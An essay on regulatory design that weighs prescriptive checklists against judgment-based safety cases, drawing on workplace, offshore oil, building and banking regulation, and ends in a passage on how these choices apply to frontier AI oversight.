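# Checklists or judgment: what happens to rigor when regulators stop prescribing how safety is shown, and what it means for frontier AI safety cases

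## What prescriptive rules, judgment-based assurance and rigor mean

A government that regulates safety must decide what firms have to do and how they have to show they have done it. It can prescribe both in advance, specifying materials, tests and numerical values in enough detail that an inspector needs little more than a checklist. Or it can set an aim, let each firm decide how to meet it, and ask the firm to justify its choice. Over the past half century, regulators in many countries have moved some way from the first approach towards the second.

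Britain was early to move away from prescriptive safety rules. In 1972 an inquiry under Lord Robens counted nine main groups of workplace safety statutes and about 500 sets of subordinate rules, and concluded that there was "too much law". The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 then gave employers general duties, as Decker (2018) recounts in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a review published by the UK government. Regulators in other fields later made similar changes. In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced a complicated set of prescriptive building codes with one that states the results required. The US Food and Drug Administration now advises medical device makers to test their production software in proportion to the risk a fault would pose. US banking regulators issued guidance in 2026 that leaves banks to fit their checks on a model to the risk it carries.

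### One rule about rain, written four ways

A prescriptive rule states the exact step, test, material or number a firm must use. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *E2 External Moisture Acceptable Solution E2/AS1* (2025), which covers how to keep rain out of New Zealand houses, consists largely of such rules. The designer adds up a risk score for a wall, and the score determines whether the wall needs a drained cavity, a gap behind the outer cladding where water that gets past the cladding can run down and out. To form the cavity, the builder fixes vertical battens between 18 and 25 mm thick and at least 45 mm wide. An inspector can check all of this with a tape measure and some arithmetic, without having to judge whether that particular wall will stay dry.

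A performance-based code states the result that a building or product must achieve and leaves the method open. One example is Clause E2 of New Zealand's Building Code, reproduced in the Department of Building and Housing's *Compliance Document for New Zealand Building Code Clause E2 External Moisture* (2011). It requires roofs and exterior walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness, damage to building elements, or both". It does not specify battens, and a wall with no cavity complies if it stays dry enough. But someone has to decide what counts as undue, usually from drawings, before the wall has been through a winter. Other performance rules are more exact. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 US National Academies study of high-hazard industries, gives the example of a duty to show that everyone in a building can get out within a set time.

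A principle-based rule states a broad aim or duty, and the firm has to work out how to meet it and justify the answer. Clause E2 also contains such a rule, which requires buildings to offer "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside. This differs from "undue dampness" by degree, and many writers do not distinguish the two kinds of rule. Decker groups principles, outcomes and performance standards as "goals-based regulation". Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules* that some scholars treat the labels as synonyms and others do not.

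*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output. Prescriptive rules apply to acting, performance rules to output, and management-based rules to planning. Under a management-based rule, the firm must study its own hazards, write down how it will control them, and usually keep records to show that it followed the plan. A rain rule of this type would require the builder to list every place where water could get in, choose a construction detail for each, name who inspects it and when, and record the repairs, but it would not specify the width of a batten or how dry the wall must be.

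One of their main examples is food. US inspectors examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry firms to find the points in their own process where they could control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and plan what to do if it exceeded the limit. Inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but a firm can start work without having its plan approved. The National Academies point out that such rules are also prescriptive, since they specify how managers must manage and allow no substitute.

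Real regimes mix these forms, as New Zealand's rain rules do. The batten dimensions are optional because they belong to a deemed-to-satisfy solution, a published design or method that counts as compliance with a performance-based code if a firm follows it. This one applies to timber-framed buildings of up to three storeys and 10 m. A designer with a taller building or a different wall design has to show compliance another way, for instance by a laboratory test that exposes a cladding sample to water under steady and then cyclic pressure. BRANZ, a New Zealand building research organization, remarked in *E2 and E2/AS1* (2010) that people in the industry often misunderstand or misquote the difference between the code and the solution.

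Britain's workplace regulator uses a stricter version of the same device. It had 53 Approved Codes of Practice in 2011, according to Decker. A firm may depart from a code, but if it is then prosecuted, the court can find it at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in another way. The regulator also keeps some plain prescriptive rules, for example where hazards are obvious and severe. Such a rule can serve as a floor, a minimum that judgment may not go below. *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a later chapter of the 2018 National Academies study, describes pipeline and offshore oil regulators in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway. Each country uses some combination of the basic types of regulation.

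Official labels are therefore a poor guide to how much freedom a firm has. In 2011 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales replaced many detailed rules with ten principles, a list of outcomes and non-binding examples of good conduct. Decker reports that the 2014 handbook still ran to more than 400 pages, and that some lawyers read the examples as rules.

The same range of options exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Schuett and colleagues offer the principle that such systems "should be safe and secure", and the rule that a developer must evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The rule leaves open which tests to run and what result should stop the release. A regulator could tighten it by specifying the test protocol, and further by specifying the score that would stop the release.

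### Who judges, and on what evidence

Validation means producing evidence that a process, a piece of software or a model does what it is meant to do. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. A regulator can do this by prescribing each test. Under judgment-based assurance, someone instead reasons about risk to decide how much and what kind of checking each case needs, and someone else reviews the decision. For example, a factory might run forty scripted tests on the software that controls a sterilizer and only a quick trial of the software that schedules staff holidays, and then have to defend the difference to an inspector.

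An assessor is anyone who judges a firm's evidence. The firm's own engineers usually do this first. Banks also employ internal validators to check models their colleagues built. Firms pay outside auditors, and some building regimes let private certifiers approve work that would otherwise go to the local authority. Government inspectors and bank examiners work for the state and often see only what the firm has written down. The choice of assessor matters more as rules get looser because regulators typically have little discretion under specific rules and a good deal under principles, as Schuett and colleagues observe.

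Gaming and capture can distort a verdict even when the assessor is competent. A firm games an assessment when it meets the wording of a requirement, or shapes the evidence, so that the verdict is better than the facts warrant. Loose rules do not prevent this. Decker cites research suggesting that people under precise rules get creative about whether the rule covers the facts, while people given goals get creative about what the goal means. Capture happens when an assessor gradually comes to serve the firm it assesses, because of pay, career prospects, dependence on the firm for information or a shared outlook. Decker describes a subtle form in which a regulator relies more and more on the industry's own experts to define what the regulation requires.

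In a safety case, a firm sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The firm starts with a main claim, such as that a tank can safely hold chlorine at a particular site. It breaks that claim into smaller ones about corrosion, valves and operators, and supports each with tests, calculations or records. An assessor then decides whether the argument holds.

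### Rigor, in parts that one can measure

Defenders of checklists and of judgment both tend to claim rigor, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. Here, rigor means how likely a regime is to find real faults, to reach the same verdict no matter who does the assessment, and to act on what it finds. A regime may do well on one of these and badly on another, so it helps to measure them separately.

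The most direct measure of rigor is the share of existing faults that assessors find. Calculating it requires an independent estimate of how many faults there were. Researchers can plant faults and count how many the assessors find, have a second team repeat the inspection, or wait to see what fails.

Reliability is the degree to which different assessors reach the same verdict on the same case. It depends on how specific the rule is, as speed limits show. Two police officers with radar guns will nearly always agree on whether a car was doing more than 70 miles an hour. From 1995 to 1998, Montana had no numerical daytime limit and told drivers to be "reasonable and prudent" instead. A study that Decker summarizes found that drivers and police read the phrase in many different ways, that roadside confrontations increased, and that contested cases accumulated in the courts.

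Validity is the degree to which a verdict matches the true state of the thing assessed. The radar gun measures speed well, but using it doesn't require anyone to judge whether 70 was safe in that day's fog. High reliability can go with low validity. In an invented example, two assessors read the same 100 building files, and 13 of the buildings have a fault. Three of the faults are obvious, and both assessors fail those files. In the other ten buildings the same window joint will leak, and neither assessor knows to look for it. One assessor passes five sound buildings that the other fails. The assessors therefore agree on 95 of the 100 files but miss ten of the 13 faults.

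| | Both pass | Both fail | Assessors disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound buildings | 82 | 0 | 5 | 87 |
| Faulty buildings | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 92 | 3 | 5 | 100 |

The assessors agree on 95 of the 100 files, but together they found only 3 of the 13 faulty buildings. The second opinion added nothing because both assessors missed the same 10. Counting correct verdicts doesn't reveal much either. If one assessor wrongly failed two of the disputed buildings and the other wrongly failed three, they were right on 88 and 87 files, but those scores are high only because most of the buildings were sound.

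Chance could account for most of the agreement on 95 files. One assessor passed 95 files and the other 94, so they would have agreed on about 90 if they had assigned the same numbers of passes and fails at random. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and for these two assessors it is about 0.52.

Disagreement, on the other hand, always counts against validity. If two assessors reach different pass-or-fail verdicts on the same file, one of them must be wrong, so a pair who differ on 20 files have made at least 20 errors between them.

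Validity is the hardest part to measure, because the truth often becomes known late or never. Nobody can directly observe how well a nuclear plant would resist a meltdown or how a new building will behave in an earthquake, so regulators rely instead on simulations and expert prediction. Decker repeats a warning from earlier researchers that this can end in "legitimate self-delusion".

What happens after an assessor finds a fault also matters. Useful measures are the share of known faults that firms correct, how long they take, and whether the assessor can stop a sale or an opening in the meantime. Prescriptive regimes can also be weak on this. Decker mentions cases in which the US Environmental Protection Agency chose not to enforce certain statutes.

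Little research compares regimes on measures like these. Decker found few systematic comparisons of rules and goals, and relied mostly on existing academic and policy research, plus discussions with regulators for three UK case studies. The UK government published the review in May 2018, but Decker had finished it in September 2015, so it covers nothing later. Its examples also lean towards places that adopted goals or switched to them, because those experiments attract the most attention. Judging such a switch fairly requires knowing what would have happened under the old rules, which a case study of a single reform can seldom establish.

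## The case for judgment

Two British inquiries set out most of the case for replacing checklists with judgment. Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who had gone on to run the state coal industry, and his colleagues reviewed workplace safety law in *Safety and Health at Work* (1972). Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, reported in 1990 on the explosions and fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in July 1988 and killed 167 men. The legal scholar Julia Black later studied how financial regulators used similar ideas. Her *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) accepts many of the benefits but gives more space to how such a regime can go wrong.

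There are four main arguments for judgment: rules go out of date, a uniform checklist makes people spend effort on trivial items, ticking boxes replaces thinking about hazards, and a firm knows its own system best, so it should have to prove that the system is safe.

### Rules go out of date

Technology changes faster than governments can amend their rules. A rule written for old equipment may not protect people who work with new equipment, and may stop a firm from using a safer method. On this argument, the law should state the aim and leave the technical detail to a document that officials can revise quickly.

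The Robens committee found that in 1972 Britain still had regulations from 1902 on making felt hats, from 1903 on cutting files by hand, and from 1921 on a lead-making process that nobody used any more. New regulations under the Factories Act took an average of five years to get from first draft to final text, and one set took 15. The committee preferred the approach in the asbestos regulations of 1969, which required employers to protect workers from dangerous exposure to asbestos dust. In a separate technical note, the factory inspectors published the figures they would use to interpret that duty.

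But a broad aim can leave firms unsure what enforcers will accept. Black points out that such firms may stick to cautious, familiar methods and so never use the flexibility they have been given. To address this, the Robens committee recommended keeping the detail but moving much of it into voluntary codes of practice, which inspectors could still take into account when they ordered a firm to improve.

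Many hazards also change slowly, and a fixed rule can work well on them. The committee reported that accidents at power presses, in which workers often lost fingers or hands, fell 68%, from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971, after detailed regulations came in during 1965. These raw counts aren't adjusted for the number of presses in use, and the committee accepted that nobody could prove the regulations had caused the fall. But it still called the figures "strong prima facie evidence" that regulations can work. It advised considering whether both the problem and the remedy could be described precisely and were unlikely to change. This limits the argument from obsolescence to areas where technology or knowledge is changing.

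### A uniform checklist spends effort on trivial items

Inspectors have limited time, and some workplaces are far more dangerous than others. Giving every site the same visit, or every machine the same test, leaves less time for the dangerous ones. Someone should therefore decide case by case where to look hardest.

Staffing levels in Britain supported this argument. A speaker in a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard's *Safety and health at work* cited the chief inspector's figure of 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, or about 310 factories each. The inspectorate still tried to give every factory a general inspection at least once every four years. The Robens committee thought routine visits were "brief, superficial and usually unproductive". It wanted inspectors to use accident statistics, technical information and local knowledge to choose their targets, even if that meant visiting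 some workplaces less often. This was the committee's strong impression, but it did not compare the faults that inspectors found on routine and targeted visits.

It did have some evidence that the rules covered the wrong things. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and found that only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents (19%) involved a clear breach of regulations. The inspectors thought more regulations would not have helped, because most accidents had to do with working habits, untidy sites and human error.

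This survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counted the accidents that happened and could not show how many the regulations had prevented. If a rule about guard rails stops nearly all falls from scaffolding, the remaining accidents will mostly be of other kinds, and few will involve a breach. The chief inspector of factories wrote in 1969 that physical safeguards were now preventing a very large number of accidents. Deaths in factories had also fallen under the old system, from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. The committee acknowledged that record, though it also credited better medicine and rising expectations. It replied that progress seemed to have stalled, since annual deaths at work showed no clear trend between 1961 and 1970.

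Uniform rules caused the same problem offshore. Before Piper Alpha, regulators applied one rigid set of regulations to every installation and enforced it by inspection, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). But a large production platform with a big crew needs different protection from a small one that is normally unmanned. Cullen took a different approach to subsea isolation valves, which can cut off a pipeline before its contents feed a fire on the platform. As a minister explained in Hansard's *Offshore installations*, Cullen wanted each operator to demonstrate that it had made adequate provision against the hazards from its own pipelines, rather than an immediate requirement to fit the valves everywhere.

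Choosing where to look also carries a risk, because if the assessor ranks the hazards wrongly, a serious fault can go unnoticed in a place that everyone considers safe. The Robens committee proposed occasional spot checks to cover this and thought they would work as well as a full program of regular visits, but it offered no data on that point either. Spot checks can reveal a bad ranking only if some of them cover the sites ranked least hazardous.

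### Ticking boxes replaces thinking about hazards

A checklist can include only the hazards its writers foresaw. People responsible for completing it will attend to what is on it and may come to see everything else as somebody else's job, which makes them less likely to notice a hazard it omits. This is a particular problem in complicated systems where unexpected combinations of events cause accidents.

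This argument was central to the Robens committee's case. The committee called apathy the most important single reason for accidents at work, and believed that the huge body of detailed law made it worse by teaching people that safety was the government's business. A US inquiry into the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant later reached a similar conclusion. It found that the regulatory system had produced "rule-following automatons", as Decker recounts, and that staff training had put too little emphasis on the principles of reactor safety.

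In finance the worry was more about gaming the rules, which Black calls "creative compliance", than about inattention. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator at the time, argued that detailed rules had failed to stop firms from misselling financial products to the public, and that a long rulebook drew attention to the letter of the rules at the expense of their spirit.

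Critics of Robens doubted that fewer rules would make anyone think harder. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) collects some of their reactions. Neil Kinnock, then a Labour backbencher, summed up the philosophy as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety." Lady Summerskill, a Labour peer, predicted that irresponsible employers would rejoice. The Trades Union Congress told the committee that standards would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. Some readers also took Robens's remarks about apathy as blaming workers for their own injuries.

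The committee had tried to head off these complaints. "We are not advocating a slacker approach," it wrote, and it said that employers should look first to their own attitudes. Its proposals were fairly formal. Firms would have to write down their safety policy and consult their workers, and the committee urged them to put a named director in charge. Inspectors would gain the power to issue improvement notices. The committee described one firm with monthly safety meetings, safety audits and strict permit procedures whose accident rate was about a fifth of the average for its industry. The example shows that good self-regulation exists, but not that loosening the law produces it, because the firm achieved its record under the old rules.

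### The firm knows its own system best

An oil company's staff know their platform better than any visiting inspector, and only the company can control how the platform runs from day to day. If whoever has that knowledge and control ought to prove that a dangerous activity is safe, then the company should make the argument and the regulator should test it.

*Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) presents this as the core of Cullen's reasoning. Barrell headed the new offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Under the regulations it proposed, the operator or owner of each installation would have to write a safety case showing that it had identified every hazard capable of causing a major accident, that its system for managing safety was adequate, and that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. A company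 may stop adding precautions when the cost of the next one is so disproportionate to the risk that insisting on it would be unreasonable, but the company must prove that it has reached that point.

Barrell saw writing the safety case as part of the benefit. A company that has to work out how a gas leak could spread, or how a crew would reach shelter, should come to understand its own platform better. A regulator's checklist would not require that work.

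But the firm that knows its weak points best is also best placed to hide them. For example, after a colliery waste tip slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966, Robens himself, as chairman of the National Coal Board, wrongly blamed "natural unknown springs" under the tip. Ashton notes that later evidence showed the springs were common knowledge. The Coal Board was also slow to admit liability.

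Cullen held that the regulator must not take the operator's word. Chemical plants on land only had to give the regulator certain information, but offshore the regulator would have to formally accept the safety case. Barrell argued that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration of safety and then not rule on it. Cullen also wanted minimum standards to be kept and to be tough, because he expected them to push companies to improve.

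All this requires a large staff. Barrell's division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, and aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government promised to raise the division's budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. Cullen's version of the argument is therefore a poor justification for cutting a regulator's staff, even though governments often adopt looser rules hoping to save money.

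### Trust and competence

Black is more explicit than either inquiry about what a principle-based regime needs to work. The regulator and the firms have to deal closely with each other and have mutual trust. Firms have to want to do more than the minimum, and the regulator has to explain its goals clearly and enforce them predictably. She adds that a culture of frequent litigation, as in the United States, makes all of this harder.

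Firms also need to be competent. Under a principle, a firm's compliance staff must do work that the regulator's rulebook used to do for them. Black argues that this can strengthen an already strong compliance department but overload a weak one, and she cites research suggesting that compliance was the least developed part of financial institutions' internal controls. Trust poses a similar problem, because a principle-based regime can help build it but cannot work well unless much of it already exists.

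These conditions narrow the case for judgment considerably. They are most likely to hold in a settled industry with experienced firms and a regulator that knows them well. The argument that prescriptive rules go out of date is strongest in new industries, because their technology changes fastest, but firms and regulators there have had little time to build trust or skill.

The financial crisis tested the idea soon after the FSA adopted it. The British bank Northern Rock suffered a run in 2007, and a parliamentary committee found a "substantial failure of regulation" in the FSA's supervision of it. The committee criticized the FSA's risk-based supervision, a related but separate policy of concentrating on the firms that posed the most risk. Even so, Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, wrote that the reputation of the principle-based approach had been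 badly damaged. Ford (2010), a Canadian legal scholar, defended the approach. She concluded that principles are risky without an effective regulator, and that rushing to write more rules would be a mistake.

Ford may be right, but if every failure is taken as proof that the regulator was too weak or the firms too untrustworthy, then no failure can count against principles-based regulation. Testing this defense requires someone to check for trust, competence and an effective regulator beforehand, and then see whether the regimes that had them did better.

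### What the view predicts

The four arguments lead to predictions that researchers can test. The main one is that assessors who use judgment will find at least as many serious faults as assessors who use a checklist, while firms produce less paperwork. Another is that firms and inspectors will spend the time they save on the riskiest items.

Suppose a factory spends 100 hours testing its sterilizer software and another 100 testing its holiday-scheduling software. Without a uniform checklist, it might spend 150 hours on the sterilizer software and 20 on the scheduling software. Defenders of judgment predict that it would then find more of the faults that could leave instruments unsterile, in 30 fewer hours. It may well miss a few more scheduling faults, which they would accept. But if the factory cut testing of the scheduling software to 20 hours and kept the sterilizer software at 100, it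 would save money without making anything safer. If it cut testing of both, that would support the critics of Robens.

A fall in paperwork is therefore not evidence for the view by itself. Neither is a fall in reported faults, because the product may have improved or people may have stopped looking. A fair test needs an independent count of the serious faults in the product and a record of how people spent their time before and after the change.

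## The case for fixed rules

A factory that may decide for itself how much to test its sterilizer software can cut the testing to save money. Defenders of fixed rules expect firms to do this often and inspectors to have trouble proving it. They accept that a fixed rule will fit some cases badly, but argue that a rough rule can still protect people better than a duty tailored to each case if anyone can see whether a firm has followed the rule. Much of the work behind this view concerns taxes, banks and medical prediction, so some of it applies to factories and buildings only by analogy.

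### Who works out what the law requires

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, compares who decides what a law requires in a particular case, and when. With a rule, the government decides in advance and publishes the answer. With a standard, which is roughly what a principle-based rule is, the firm has to estimate the answer before it acts, and an inspector or court works it out again afterwards.

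Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so the choice depends heavily on how often people will apply the law. Suppose a ministry needs 1,000 hours of research to fix the dimensions of a drained wall cavity, and a builder and an inspector then need two hours between them to apply the rule to each house. A standard requiring adequately dry walls takes only 100 hours to write, but the builder and inspector need 20 hours per house to settle what it means. For ten houses, the standard takes 300 hours in total and the rule takes 1,020. The totals are equal at 50 houses. At 1,000 houses, the rule takes 3,000 hours and the standard takes 20,100.

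Kaplow also expects the choice to affect behavior. People are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A small builder who cannot afford an engineer's opinion on what counts as "adequate" has to guess, and a court may not explain the word until years after the wall is built.

Kaplow treats the length and detail of a law as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. A rule can be one line or 600 pages long, and a standard can tell a judge to weigh one factor or twenty. Someone who wants fixed rules can therefore agree with Robens that there is too much law.

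### A crude rule that people obey

Economists generally prefer taxing a harmful activity to restricting it, because a tax allows the activity to continue where it is worth more than the harm. *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that governments often use bans and limits anyway because violations are easier to catch. If a state puts an extra tax on liquor sold on Sundays, shops can record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector has to go through the books to prove it. With a ban on Sunday sales, the inspector only has to drive past the shop.

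An invented example shows how much builders must cheat before a crude rule costs less overall than a refined one. Of 100 new houses, 40 stand on exposed sites, where a wall without a drained cavity will leak and cost $40,000 to repair. The other 60 are sheltered and don't need a cavity. Each cavity costs $5,000. The refined rule requires one only on exposed sites and lets the builder assess the exposure. The crude rule requires one in every house, and an inspector can see at a glance whether it is there.

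If builders are honest, the refined rule costs $200,000 and the crude rule costs $500,000, including $300,000 for unnecessary cavities. But a builder can save $5,000 by describing an exposed site as sheltered, and each false description adds $35,000 to the total cost, because a $40,000 repair replaces a $5,000 cavity. Nine false descriptions raise the cost of the refined rule to $515,000. If everyone obeys the crude rule, the refined rule costs more than the crude one once builders misdescribe more than about 21% of the exposed sites. If a repair cost only $10,000, the refined rule would be cheaper even if every builder on an exposed site cheated.

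In Shleifer and Glaeser's model, an enforcer gets a reward *A* for proving a breach and bears a cost *c* to prove it in court. Discovering a breach of a ban costs nothing, but discovering that a firm has evaded a tax costs a further *K*. The enforcer will therefore pursue a breach of the ban whenever *A* is greater than *c*, but will pursue tax evasion only when *A* is greater than *K* + *c*.

For example, let the reward be 10, the court cost 4 and the cost of discovery 8. Enforcing the ban earns the enforcer 6, while enforcing the tax loses 2, so nobody enforces the tax and every firm pollutes. The model assumes that this is worse than the ban, which closes the whole industry. If the cost of discovery fell to 3, the enforcer would pursue tax evaders too, and the tax would be the better policy because the most valuable firms could stay open. The argument therefore supports crude rules where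 enforcement is weak, but much less so where inspectors are skilled and plentiful.

A government could try to solve the problem by paying enforcers more for each conviction, but this would encourage them to bring bad cases. Plain rules also make enforcers easier to supervise. An inspector's manager can easily check whether the inspector overlooked a missing cavity, but it is much harder to show that the inspector was too lenient about the wind. Neighbors and competitors can report breaches of a plain rule as well.

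In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), the American law professor Steinzor applied similar reasoning to offshore oil. She opposed bringing British-style safety cases to the United States, where the regulator had only 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or roughly 60 facilities per inspector. She thought even a minimally effective safety case regime would need many times as many inspectors. She also objected that Britain keeps offshore safety cases confidential, which prevents most outsiders from checking them.

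Crude rules also have loopholes. Shleifer and Glaeser note that when Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, the banks borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts with Western firms. Breaches of a crude rule are easy to see, but this is an advantage only as long as firms cannot get the same result in a less visible way.

### Simple rules when the past is a poor guide

Even an honest firm may not be able to use a detailed rule well. In a speech called *The dog and the frisbee*, the Bank of England officials Haldane and Madouros (2012) pointed out that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant. They argued that bank regulators, too, should rely on a few simple measures.

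Their argument depends on the difference between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. When the probabilities are known, a detailed formula can account for every difference between cases. When someone has to estimate them from a short history, a formula with many parts will pick up accidents of that history and predict badly. The first international agreement on bank capital, in 1988, was 30 pages long and sorted assets into five risk weights. Its 2004 successor was 347 pages long and let banks use their own models, which could require a large bank to estimate several thousand figures for its loans alone. A typical credit model was based on 20 to 30 years of data, which barely covers one cycle of crises.

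Haldane and Madouros tested two measures on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Both measures compare a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, with its assets, but the official ratio counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones, while the simple leverage ratio counts all assets equally. In the financial crisis, 37 of the banks failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, their official ratios were not significantly different from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were lower by a statistically significant 1.2 percentage points on average.

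The result reversed for about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. For these banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros suggested that detailed measures may work better for simple banks. Another explanation they offered is that American banks already had to meet a leverage rule and may have responded by buying riskier assets. No international rule set a minimum leverage ratio when the ratio predicted failure among the large banks, and it might predict less well once banks had a reason to manage it.

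Haldane and Madouros also tested how much data a detailed model needs. They fitted a model with five indicators of a bank's health to random samples of the American banks, then used it to predict failures among the rest. With samples of 100 banks, it predicted failures less accurately than each indicator alone, and even less accurately than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With samples of 1,000, it was still less accurate than a single measure of liquidity.

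Later work gives qualified support. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) found that simple methods can beat complex ones at setting capital requirements, especially when data are scarce or extreme losses are relatively common. Two of the researchers had also done the research behind the large-bank test, so this is not independent confirmation. The BIS, an international institution owned by central banks, published a 2013 speech that compared leverage with risk weights before the crisis. The correlation was −0.6, so risk weights, the more refined measure, indicated falling risk while banks were borrowing more.

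None of this supports a long prescriptive rulebook. Haldane and Madouros wanted a shorter one, with fewer but more experienced supervisors who would use more judgment. But they wanted strict limits on the results a bank's own model could produce, and preferred to remove such models from the capital rules. De Gregorio (2012), in a comment on the speech, agreed that simpler rules would make officials less defensive, but noted that there was no clear explanation of why the international rules had become so complex. Without that explanation, it is hard to be confident that a new simple rule would stay simple.

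### Formulas against experts

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl raised a more general doubt about judgment by asking whether experts predict better than a formula when both have the same information. To predict a relapse, for example, a psychiatrist might read a patient's test scores and history, while a formula would give each item a fixed weight and add them up.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgment in health and human behavior. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts were in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counted 64 studies that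 favored the formula, 64 that found about equal accuracy and eight that favored the expert. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate.

This is strong evidence against assuming that an experienced assessor will weigh the facts better than a fixed score. But it only concerns how information is combined, and someone still has to collect it. A formula for judging walls cannot allow for a badly sealed window if nobody has recorded the seal. Researchers also usually derive such formulas from many past cases with known outcomes, whereas a committee may choose the numbers in a safety rule by argument and compromise. Patients seldom have much reason to manipulate their scores, while a firm that knows the formula can concentrate on whatever it counts.

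### When the clear rule is wrong

Critics of prescription reply that even a clear rule can require the wrong test. Every firm can then pass and still sell something dangerous, and after an accident a firm can defend itself by saying truthfully that it did what the government asked. Critics point to England's Class 0 fire rating, which helped combustible cladding reach tall buildings.

The presidential commission on the 2010 blowout at the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico backed this reply. Hopkins recounts in *Explaining “Safety Case”* that the commission dealt at length with the defects of the American regulator's prescriptive regime. It recommended an approach "similar to the 'safety case' approach in the North Sea". But Steinzor observed that the regulator was also very short of inspectors, so the disaster is poor evidence on whether the form of the rules was to blame. A regulator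 with too few people to enforce prescriptive rules would also have too few to challenge thousands of pages of safety-case argument.

Defenders of rules answer that a bad rule is at least public. Engineers, journalists and rival firms can read it, show that it is wrong and press the government to change it, and one amendment corrects it for everyone. A bad judgment may be recorded in a confidential file, and finding one does little to reveal others. Discretion can also shield a firm, which can point to the regulator's acceptance of its safety case. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticized safety cases for encouraging their writers to look for evidence that a system is safe.

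After the financial crisis, regulators agreed a 3% minimum leverage ratio, which Haldane and Madouros could compare directly with the record of the crisis. They calculated that large banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure, and that about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms. Nobody could have criticized a duty to hold "adequate" capital so precisely. But publishing a number does not ensure that anyone will correct it, and new regulations can take years, as the Robens committee found. Until someone corrects the number, the same mistake affects every firm that follows the rule, while firms that use their own judgment will at least make some different mistakes.

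### Where firms would use their freedom

Defenders of fixed rules expect firms to use discretion most where they gain most from it. Suppose that each hour of testing the sterilizer software delays a profitable product, while testing the holiday-scheduling software delays nothing. Defenders of judgment expect the factory to move hours to the sterilizer software because a fault there could hurt someone, but defenders of fixed rules expect it to cut sterilizer testing first and write a plausible justification.

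Researchers can test for gaming by comparing what firms reported with what later happened. Gaming should produce errors that mostly favor the firm and grow with the money at stake, whereas honest errors should fall in both directions, and their size should not depend on the money. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) reports the gaming pattern for German banks. The pattern should weaken where inspectors can easily check the firm's claims.

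The best way to test whether firms understate risk to save money is to compare similar assessments that differ in whether a low estimate saves the firm money. A general tendency to understate risk would not be enough evidence, because engineers and bankers may simply be too optimistic. If firms understate risk just as much when they gain nothing by it, better data and training might solve the problem, and the case for taking the decision away from them would be weaker.

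## The case for combining the two

The Robens committee thought detailed regulations had worked for power presses, and Haldane and Madouros wanted bank supervisors to use more judgment alongside a few simple limits. People on both sides therefore accept that some requirements need more detail than others. A third view, which builds on this, is that regulators should set the level of detail separately for each requirement and change it as they learn more.

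Schuett and colleagues give the fullest version of this view for frontier AI. They recommend that governments start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and have regulators closely oversee how developers meet them. They also want governments to urgently build the regulators' expertise in the meantime, and to turn more of the requirements into rules as good practice becomes clearer.

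Regulation would be substantial even in the early stage. A developer might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new frontier system. Outside parties would test the system and check whether the developer had followed its own safety policy. Regulators would need the power to investigate and correct bad practice, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. This regime would apply only to the few companies at the frontier.

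### How specific, and who decides

Schuett and colleagues propose a two-step method. The first step is to set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be. A rule that prescribes a particular behavior makes sense only if experts understand the risk and know that the behavior reduces it. A strong need for legal certainty also favors detail. So does a conflict between a firm's interests and the public's, although close oversight can sometimes substitute for detailed rules.

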